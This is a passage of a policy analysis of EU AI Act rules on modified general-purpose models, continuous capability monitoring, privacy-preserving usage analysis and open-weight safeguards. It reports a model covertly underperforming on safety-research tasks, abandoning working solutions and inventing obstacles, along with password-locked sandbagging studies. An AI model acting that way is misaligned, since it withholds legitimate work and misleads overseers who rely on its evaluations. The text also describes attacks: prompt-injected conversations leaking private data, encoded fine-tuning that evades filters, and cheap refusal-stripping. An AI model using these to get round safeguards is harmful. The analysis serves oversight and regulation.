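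The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, calls it forward-looking and says its approach may change. The rule still seems to apply, as the Commission's answers to common questions included it in April 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) cites guidelines dated 18 July 2026 on the scope of the general-purpose rules. This is probably a slip, since the original guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, but a firm close to the threshold should check. The fallback may also change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, the fallback for those models would rise tenfold.

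### Who assesses smaller modifications

The Commission set the threshold partly because of foreseeability. Its guidelines say that when a modification uses more than a third of the original compute, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" the change in systemic risk, so the modifier must assess it. They don't say that the original provider can foresee the effects of every smaller change. But the modifier normally has no duty under Article 55 to assess those effects, so either the original provider is responsible for assessing them or nobody is.

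A provider may not be able to predict precisely how fine-tuning will change a model, though the law probably doesn't require that much precision. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems exempt changes that the provider determined in advance and covered in its first assessment. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered whether a similar exemption could work for general-purpose models. A provider would need to calculate, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon.

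The security firm's other duties under the Act depend on the rules for AI *systems*, which use a different test. A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a system can also become high-risk when someone repurposes it. The assistant probably isn't high-risk while it defends networks, but it could become high-risk if the firm started selling it to evaluate employees, even without further training. From December 2027, that change would bring heavy duties.

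### Arguments over the one-third rule

The main criticism is that compute is a poor measure of how a modification changes risk. Experiments have repeatedly shown that a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove many of a model's refusals. The rule can also be too strict. A firm that spent just over 10^25 FLOP teaching the model in the example to write better in minority languages would take on the full systemic-risk duties, even if the model became no more dangerous.

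The counting method leaves further gaps. A modifier must count the compute it uses to generate private training data, including examples it discards, but not the compute that trained a stronger "teacher" model whose answers it copies. Such copying can improve a weaker model with little compute. The method also doesn't combine successive modifications by different firms. If one firm adds 20% to the original compute and a second adds another 20%, neither crosses the threshold, though together they have added 40%.

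Defenders of the rule mostly argue that it gives firms certainty and limits the burden of testing. A firm can apply it in a few minutes, before it starts training. Williams and colleagues noted in March 2025 that Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If just 1% of those needed 20 business days of testing each, the total would be 180,000 days of work even with one tester per model, and there are not nearly enough qualified testers. They also found verifiable examples of concrete harm from modifiers "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm. The European Commission argues that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

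The burden argument seems strong for ordinary modifiers. The certainty argument is weaker than it looks, because one third is only an indicative figure and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. In its answers, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, but also that case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. A firm that stripped the safeguards from a leading model and sold the result might therefore be a provider even if it spent only $5 on training.

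Williams and colleagues suggest that a criterion for regulating modifiers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too inclusive. The one-third rule is usually easy to measure and covers very few modifiers, but it is a bad proxy for risk, and firms could game it by splitting up their training.

### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what the original and modified models do. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says the collection containing the study informed the guidelines. The Commission nevertheless chose compute as the measure.

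Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |C(original, i) − C(modified, i)|

where C is the capability score and i runs over the domains. If d exceeds a set limit, the modified model counts as new. Suppose a fine-tune raises all four scores by half a point, so that d is 2. Another fine-tune that raises one score by two points and leaves the rest alone also has a d of 2. Taking the largest single difference would separate the two cases, giving 0.5 and 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum partly because it adds up correctly when successive modifications push the scores in the same direction. This would help with the two firms that each add 20%.

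They also consider comparing the models' answers question by question. A measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement) is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and a lower κ means a bigger change. If both versions get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. The result depends heavily on the questions, which is useful here because a regulator could choose questions about hacking.

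Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad scores because breadth is what defines a general-purpose model. That choice seems wrong for systemic risk because, by their own account, the method would not treat a model as new if it had improved at only a few specific tasks, as a security firm's fine-tuned model might. The scores also leave out propensities, so a model might look unchanged if the only difference was that it had stopped refusing requests. They suggest adding a propensity profile in future work and do not try to settle when a modification creates or removes systemic risk. Neither method would detect the security assistant's network tools, because the study treats tools as part of the system around the model.

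The study also sets no limit for d or κ, since Pacchiardi and colleagues regard that as a policy choice. Even with a limit, a firm would have to test its model before it knew whether the law required it to. To reduce that burden, they suggest experiments that link behavioural change to facts a firm already knows, such as its fine-tuning method, compute and data. Compute could then be one of several indicators, and the type of data might well matter more.

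### Regulating the original developer, the modifier or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which governments can combine: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to guard against modification, and relying on liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct regulation could require the modifier to register, update the original documentation or test the modified model. A lighter version would only require the modifier to stay within the limits of the original developer's safety case. The security firm might then have to show that its assistant still refuses to plan attacks and that a person still approves changes to firewalls. Williams and colleagues would regulate a modifier only if its changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulation would meaningfully reduce that risk. They also worry about the cost to small firms.

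Under the second policy, the original developer could test likely modifications before release, vet customers, leave wider safety margins and withdraw access from anyone who fine-tunes on dangerous data. One example in the paper is a cap on fine-tuning at 10% of the original compute. For the 3 × 10^25 model, that cap would still be about 700,000 times the compute used in the $5 fine-tune, so it would have the same weakness as the one-third rule. Vetting and monitoring seem more useful, at least while the developer controls the weights.

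Liability law can cover dangers that no regulator thought to list, but it mostly applies after someone has been harmed and may give firms too little incentive to prevent that harm. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, and they advise governments to prepare targeted rules for modifiers who can still raise risk to unacceptable levels.

EU law already combines the second and third policies. The AI Act puts nearly all the duties on the original provider, while the Product Liability Directive can treat a firm that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. The security firm might therefore have no duty to assess systemic risk but still be liable for injuries that an assessment could have prevented.

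A narrow rule based on the type of change would probably work better than one based on compute alone. It could apply to firms that modify a model already in a dangerous risk tier and either weaken its safeguards or train it on data about hacking or weapons. The security firm would know that the rule covered it, because it knows what its logs contain. The firm might only have to run the same hacking tasks and harmful requests on the original and modified models and send the provider the results. Accidental damage to safeguards would remain a problem, since a firm that trains on ordinary data has no reason to think that the rule applies to it.

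### The argument over ESM3

Compute thresholds also help determine whether a model comes under these rules at all. One test case is ESM3, a biology model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and which scientists use to design new ones. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that its developer should have systemic-risk duties but probably doesn't.

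They are concerned about biological weapons. They divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and building a pathogen. They admit this judgement is subjective, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the real-world danger. The smallest version of ESM3 is free to download, while the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

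Legally, only a *general-purpose* model can have systemic risk, and ESM3 may not qualify. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition. The Act is less clear. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should count as general, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters.

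Qureshi and colleagues say that this version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be ten times the Commission's figure. That seems too high. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

for one pass through the data. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the downloadable model fails the compute test as well as the language test.

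The Act's criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk when it falls below the threshold mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had biology in mind. But designation, too, applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would first have to accept that a wide range of protein tasks is general enough, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

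The one-third rule also applies only to general-purpose models, so if ESM3 isn't one, a laboratory that fine-tuned it on dangerous viruses would have no duty under Article 55 to assess the modified model, however much compute it used.

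## How continuous capability monitoring works

A provider can't reassess a changed model unless it notices the change. It knows about its own post-training, but it may not notice when customers connect new tools, attackers share a better way around the model's refusals, or researchers find a technique that gets more capability from the same weights. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such changes with checks that take little enough effort to repeat often. Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice* requires this monitoring throughout a model's life, and Measure 3.5 adds duties for the period after release.

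Together, the two measures imply a loop, though neither lays out a complete procedure. The provider keeps a register of its model's versions, decides in advance when to test them, runs light tests, and compares the results with those of the last version it fully assessed. If the results have changed, the provider investigates further, acts on what it finds, and records its decision.

### One turn of the loop

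Suppose the security firm fine-tuned its model through the provider's own service, so the provider holds the weights and can test them. The firm's version needs an entry in the register. Under the Code, variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards are versions of one model, and Measure 7.1 requires the provider's report to describe the versions on the market and how they differ. The entry might list the parent model, the billion tokens of incident logs, the tools the firm has connected, the filters in force, and the last full assessment that covers this version, which the provider needs for comparison with new results.

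Under Measure 1.2, a provider can define trigger points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or affordances, and it must justify its choice in its framework. A trigger based on compute would miss the firm's small fine-tune, but one based on affordances would require a test when the firm connects the model to firewall controls. The Code lists these only as examples, so the provider could also add a trigger for any fine-tuning on security data.

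The tests at these points can be "lighter-touch", for instance fully automated, and needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The provider might run 200 hacking tasks overnight, along with some harmful requests and some questions on unrelated subjects. A light test usually reveals less of what a model can do than a full assessment does, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable. To get a comparable baseline, the provider can also run the light test on every version it fully assesses. If the version it approved scored 40% on the light test, the provider should compare later versions with that 40% rather than with last month's score, because a series of small rises could otherwise pass unnoticed.

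Suppose the firm's version scores 46%. Measure 1.2 allows the provider to increase the "breadth and/or depth" of the assessment as an intermediate response. The provider could repeat the test with more tasks, then give its testers a week to study only hacking, and begin the full process only if the rise persists. In the meantime, it could let the assistant read alerts but not change firewall rules. If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to restrict or withdraw the version, or add safeguards, before going further.

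Whoever makes these decisions may be under pressure to conclude that nothing has changed. One way to satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility is to have risk management supported and monitored by an executive who doesn't also run research or products. Under Measure 10.1, the provider must keep its evaluation results for at least ten years after release and keep track of its "key decisions". If it dismissed the 46% as noise and the assistant later helped someone attack a hospital, its reasons for dismissing the score would matter more than the score itself.

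Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that regulators can't see enough of these decisions. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose any of this as a decision. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The Code already provides some of this visibility, because signatories must be able to show the AI Office their key decisions on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and a standard list of choices would help.

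### Bringing out what the model can do

For full assessments, Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to guard against poor elicitation and sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test). The methods it lists include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, better tools and more computing power.

Testers can remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and can also train the model on worked solutions to bring out ability it wasn't showing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested the second method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full capability without the password. Testers who use this method must then test the model on tasks that weren't in the training data, or they will measure memorization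 rather than ability.

The Code doesn't specify how skilled an attacker testers must match. Its rules on protecting models from theft, however, describe outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for three months put in about 630 person-days, while a ten-person evaluation team would put in 200 over the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most tests. If criminals have those resources, even a full assessment may underestimate what they could do with the model.

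Better elicitation also makes comparisons over time harder. Suppose the approved version scored 40% in January, and the firm's version scores 52% in July, after the testers have improved their harness. The provider can't tell what caused the rise until it runs the approved version in the July harness. If it scores 49%, the harness accounts for nine points and the fine-tuning for three. The nine points still matter because they mean the original assessment understated the risk of every version. The provider also has to keep the token budget constant, since a larger budget alone can raise the score.

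Guidance from outside the EU is less specific. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, calls for post-deployment monitoring plans that cover user feedback, incident response and change management. It is voluntary and doesn't say how often to test. The UK AI Security Institute's main practical contribution is Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Vanschoren (2025) writes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that Inspect supports many providers' models and includes tests of cybersecurity and safeguards, so different organisations can run the same tests in the same way.

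### Telling a real change from chance

The rise from 40% to 46% might be luck. If the two versions attempted separate random sets of n tasks, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.40, p₂ = 0.46 and n = 200, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points. Even if the two versions were equally capable, a gap of six points or more would appear over a fifth of the time. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

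A small test is also likely to miss a real change. If the firm's version were six points better, a pair of 200-task runs would show a statistically significant rise (at the usual 5% level) less than a quarter of the time. The provider would need about 1,060 tasks per run to detect it four times out of five. The Code lists sample size, significance and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real change) among the ways to show that a full evaluation is sound. Light tests are exempt, so a provider could run underpowered tests every month and truthfully report that none of them found a significant change.

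Giving both versions the same tasks can help a great deal. Some tasks are easy and some nearly impossible, and with separate sets, one version may simply draw more easy ones. With the same 200 tasks, only those on which the versions differ affect the comparison. Let b be the number that only the new version solves and c the number that only the old one solves. The rise is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

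SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If b is 20 and c is 8, the rise is again six points, but the standard error is only 2.6. If b is 45 and c is 33, the rise is the same but the standard error is 4.4, barely smaller than with separate tasks. Pairing therefore works well for a lightly fine-tuned version that succeeds and fails on mostly the same tasks as its parent.

| Test | Rise | Standard error | 95% range for the true change |
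|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 200 tasks | 6 points | 4.9 | −3.7 to +15.7 |
| Separate sets of 1,000 tasks | 6 points | 2.2 | +1.7 to +10.3 |
| Same 200 tasks, 28 results differ | 6 points | 2.6 | +0.9 to +11.1 |
| Same 200 tasks, 78 results differ | 6 points | 4.4 | −2.6 to +14.6 |

These figures assume that the tasks are independent of each other. If the 200 tasks came from 20 simulated networks, with ten tasks on each, a model that got stuck on one network might fail all ten. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks on the same network, the set would carry only as much information as

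200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

independent tasks, and the standard error for separate sets would be about 9.5 points. Adding more networks would help more than adding tasks on the same ones.

Statistical significance is also the wrong standard for judging whether a version is safe. Suppose the next risk tier begins at 50% on this test. A score of 46% on 200 tasks has a 95% range of roughly 39% to 53%, so the version may already be in that tier, even though the rise from 40% isn't significant. A cautious provider would ask whether it can rule out a dangerous level, as OpenAI did with Astra, and would treat an imprecise test as a reason to test more.

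### Analysing how people use the model

Tests can only find what someone thought to look for. Real conversations show how people use a model, but they are private and there are far too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic addresses both problems by having AI models read the conversations.

Clio takes a sample of conversations, and one model answers a set question about each, such as what the user wants done, while leaving out private details. A program then groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and short summary for each group. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5%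 for random guessing.

Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. It also runs Clio when it launches new capabilities, to look for risks that nobody predicted, which is very close to testing at a trigger point.

An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a provider could analyse a million conversations a day for about $178,000 a year. The minimum group size is a bigger limitation than the price. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations in a sample of 100,000, a type of use appears only if it makes up at least one conversation in 2,000, or about 5,000 a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. A few criminals with a handful of accounts would not show up, so the provider also needs automatic classifiers that check individual conversations for signs of an attack.

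The AI Office has encouraged usage analysis without prescribing a method. On 17 July 2026 it gave signatories a presentation on how information about real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Office described this information as a complement to pre-release evaluations. The Code lists privacy-preserving logging as one of several example methods, alongside bug bounties, user feedback, and watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use.

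The main obstacle to monitoring the security assistant is that its users are businesses. Measure 3.5 requires a provider to monitor its model inside AI systems only if the provider supplies or runs those systems, and here the security firm does. Tamkin and colleagues also left business customers out of their published results. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a set of comments in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that system-level monitoring could breach privacy and conflict with the requirements of highly regulated customers. It proposed that receiving and investigating reports from those customers would be enough. The privacy concern is fair, since incident logs reveal how to break into the companies they describe, but customers can report only what they notice. As a compromise, the security firm might run its own usage analysis and send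 the provider totals, such as the number of times the assistant changed firewall rules without approval.

### How reliable usage data are

In 2026 Anthropic opened Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that each group analysed about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations, a higher share than earlier research had suggested. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. A provider whose case for release depends on human oversight could use figures like these to check whether that oversight happens.

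METR sampled coding sessions from before and after a model release so that it could compare the two periods. A provider could do the same around any change to its model, though the people who try a new version first may differ from those who used the old one.

The answers depend heavily on how researchers phrase the questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that a model forced to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial, so the results exaggerate how often things go wrong. The instructions for writing summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm. Anthropic withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading groups. If the security firm asked "What dangerous action did the assistant take?", it would get a frightening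 and mostly worthless report. It should allow the answer "none" and have staff read some of the conversations to check the results. Anthropic's partners couldn't do this because nobody in the study was allowed to read the conversations.

The privacy protection is also in dispute. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. They tried to learn which illness an invented patient had discussed, knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. They planted conversations similar enough to the patient's to be put in the same group, with hidden instructions to include the illness in the group's summary. The attack identified the illness in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

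Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It samples conversations at random and publishes the dates only afterwards. In its own audit, a team from Imperial College London failed to identify any user in two weeks. If a study sampled one conversation in 400, an attacker would need to plant nearly 20,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send messages on that scale, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's details in advance. Continuous monitoring gives attackers more time than a single study does, but its results can stay inside the company or go only to the AI Office, and the attack fails if the attacker never sees the summaries.

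Google has a system with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, used differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what comes out. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S, the system must satisfy

P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | D′) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This holds even if a model fails to remove private details, which is the failure that Annamalai and colleagues exploited. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image generation that used Urania on real prompts, reports that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those from a method without the guarantee.

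Differential privacy prevents any single record from noticeably affecting the output, so the output can't reveal a single dangerous conversation. For safety monitoring, differential privacy is therefore better suited to questions about common uses, such as how many firms connect the model to network equipment, than to finding a rare attacker.

### Incidents and outside evaluators

Some problems become visible only through incidents. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The provider must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

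The security firm would probably learn of an accident first, so the provider needs to make reporting easy for it. The Code requires this, and a recital adds that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The same recital notes that evidence is often scattered or overwritten before anyone recognises an incident. To explain why the assistant locked a hospital's accounts, the provider must have arranged beforehand to keep the relevant records. The provider also learns as much about the model from a near miss as from an accident, for example when the assistant proposes a disastrous firewall rule and an employee stops it.

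Measure 3.5 also requires providers to support monitoring after release by giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. This requirement doesn't apply to a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. They also may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission, because training on them would make the scores useless.

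The AI Office is working out how to assess evaluators. In July 2026 it held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Financial independence may be the harder part, since few organisations have the necessary skills and many of their potential customers are the companies they would evaluate.

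### When repeated tests mislead

A test loses value once it influences training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

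The provider in the example could easily make this mistake. Suppose its monitoring shows that the assistant explains malware too readily. It trains the model to refuse a thousand similar requests, runs the same test again and gets an excellent result. That result would show that the model had learned to handle requests of that type, but would reveal little about how it handles requests in another language or hidden in a log file. Even without training on the test, a company that releases whichever version scores best on its monitoring tests will develop much the same problem, only more slowly. It should therefore keep some tests from the staff who train the model. Vanschoren reports that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, mixes public and private prompts in its safety tests for this reason. Vanschoren doubts that any fixed test can reveal unforeseen harms, and recommends also having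 experts try to break the model.

A capable model may also underperform without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks described as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

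These were research tasks, so the finding doesn't establish that models hold back on hacking tests. But if a model did hold back on them to the same degree, a true score of 46% would appear as about 29%, and the provider would conclude that the fine-tuned assistant had become *less* capable than its parent. To guard against this, a provider can adapt OpenAI's method and give the model the same tasks under several descriptions, such as a safety test, a customer's request and a training exercise. A large difference between the scores would be a reason to distrust the lowest one. The provider would have to repeat this check for each new model, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

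### How often to test

If changes happen at random times, testing at fixed intervals detects them half an interval late on average, which is about two weeks for monthly tests and three months for tests every six months. Light tests are cheap enough to run monthly or more often. At an assumed $2 per task, a 200-task test would cost $400, and 20 such tests a month would cost $96,000 a year.

Responding to false alarms costs much more. If each of the 20 tests has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a given month is

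1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

and the provider should expect about twelve a year. If each led to a full assessment by ten people over 20 business days, the provider would spend 2,400 person-days a year on changes that never happened, the work of about eleven full-time staff. Repeating each suspicious test on 1,000 new tasks would cost $2,000 a time and, with the same 5% error rate, leave fewer than one false alarm a year. Vanschoren recommends a similar approach for classifying models, in which only those that pass a capability threshold or enter high-risk fields receive the most expensive safety tests.

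The Code also sets fixed intervals, which the industry has resisted. The second draft required providers to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. *Key opportunities for improvement* objected that such reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety staff to "redundant documentation". It called for updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final Code partly addressed this objection by making framework assessments due every twelve months, or sooner if something triggers one. Providers must still update reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions, and the same objection applies to those updates.

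The objection has some force, because nothing about AI risk makes six months the right interval. A model that controls firewalls in four thousand networks should be checked more often than an equally capable one that mostly drafts letters, but the rule treats them alike. Confirming that one model hasn't changed also takes scarce testers away from other models.

If reassessment depended only on major shifts, someone, usually the provider, would have to notice each shift and judge it major. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs but testing continued. A fixed date doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and it forces the provider to consider changes outside the model, such as a new way to remove refusals, that a trigger based on training or tools would miss. Measure 1.2 lightens the burden by letting providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still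 appropriate.

The AI Office could improve on both approaches by announcing when outside developments call for new tests. Signatories must already consider relevant information from the Office when they identify risks. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following the most advanced research. That may be changing, since on 16 November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If such a review described a cheap new method of repurposing defensive security models for attacks, the provider in the example could test the assistant that week, even if its next report weren't due for five months.

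## Open weights, private fine-tuning and the limits of monitoring

The provider can run such a test only if it still has access to the assistant, which depends on who holds the weights. It may be unable to see a fine-tune on someone else's servers, even if it could easily check the same one on its own.

### What the provider can see

| Where the model runs | What someone can monitor | Who can do it | Can the provider undo the release? |
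|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers, unmodified | Conversations, accounts, use of tools | The provider | Yes |
| Provider's servers, fine-tuned by a customer | The same, plus the training data, if the contract allows | The provider | Yes |
| Another company's cloud, as a managed service | Conversations and accounts | Mainly the cloud company | Usually, through its contract |
| Downloaded weights on a user's own or rented machines | Download counts, published copies, reported incidents | Anyone, but only in part | No |

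Reading a customer's training data may not be enough to catch a dangerous fine-tune. Halawi and others (2024, cited by Williams and colleagues) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a secret code, then trained it to answer encoded harmful requests with encoded answers. Each training example looked harmless, and the model passed ordinary safety tests because it behaved normally in plain English. It followed encoded harmful instructions 99% of the time. A provider might still catch such a model in use, for instance by flagging conversations that its classifiers can't parse. But the provider can do this only if its contract allows it to monitor conversations, and a security firm may well refuse to agree to that.

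Large developers also sell their models through cloud companies. The cloud company runs the model and holds the conversations, which it may have promised customers not to share. The developer therefore depends on the cloud company to notice misuse.

A customer who rents chips and loads downloaded weights is much harder to observe, because the cloud company normally sees who pays and how many chips they use but doesn't inspect their software. The security firm's fine-tune of 6 × 10^20 FLOP would keep one H100 chip busy for about two weeks and cost under $700 at $2 an hour, too little to attract attention. Some users won't need a cloud company at all. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, reports that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the most advanced models within a year.

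The provider of a downloaded model can still read forums and test the modified copies that people publish. It would find the security firm's version only if the firm published it, and the firm has a commercial reason to keep it private. Theft limits monitoring in the same way as an open release, except that the thief may be the only one with a copy.

### Why open release moves the work forward

A provider that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it and respond if its forecast of the risks was wrong. For example, if it finds customers connecting the model to firewalls without supervision, it can restrict them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that open release permanently removes this option, along with the ability to improve safeguards or ban users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent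 and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

The AI Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, but not if their model has systemic risk. A provider of such a model could therefore discover eight months after release that its case for accepting the risk has failed, update its report as the Code requires, and have no way to restrict copies already downloaded. Recall under Article 93, the Commission's strongest remedy, could stop new downloads from the official source but wouldn't reach a copy on a gang's own machines.

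An open-weight provider therefore needs a wider safety margin at release. A company that reviews its hosted model every six months mainly has to allow for what could change before the next review. If it publishes the weights, it has to allow for changes in tools, prices and fine-tuning methods for as long as people use the model.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous it could become in the worst case. Such tests help a provider decide whether to release a model's weights, but they don't make the model safer, and they cover only the fine-tuning methods available at the time.

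### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a small amount of fine-tuning can make it accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned that knowledge.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8.4% of those used in the main phase of training. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. A less strict version added a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power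 as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, each step being one update of the weights. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the most encouraging result on open-weight safeguards so far, but it would not stop a determined attacker. The fine-tuning took about

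6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

which is seven hours on one H100, or roughly $14. Someone with a few thousand dollars could train for far longer than the experiment did. Gathering enough good text might be the harder part.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information they had never learned if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. The main test measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

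Filtering training data seems better suited to biology than to hacking. Few customers need a model that knows how to make a virus more infectious, but security firms want one that understands break-ins. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a general-purpose model would filter out.

A provider also has to choose its filter before pre-training, often months before any test could show that the model is dangerous. If it finds the danger just before release, it has to train the model again to apply the filter.

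### Training that resists tampering

Developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model and that later fine-tuning couldn't remove. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests for such safeguards in open-weight models and found that current ones largely fail under systematic attack. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

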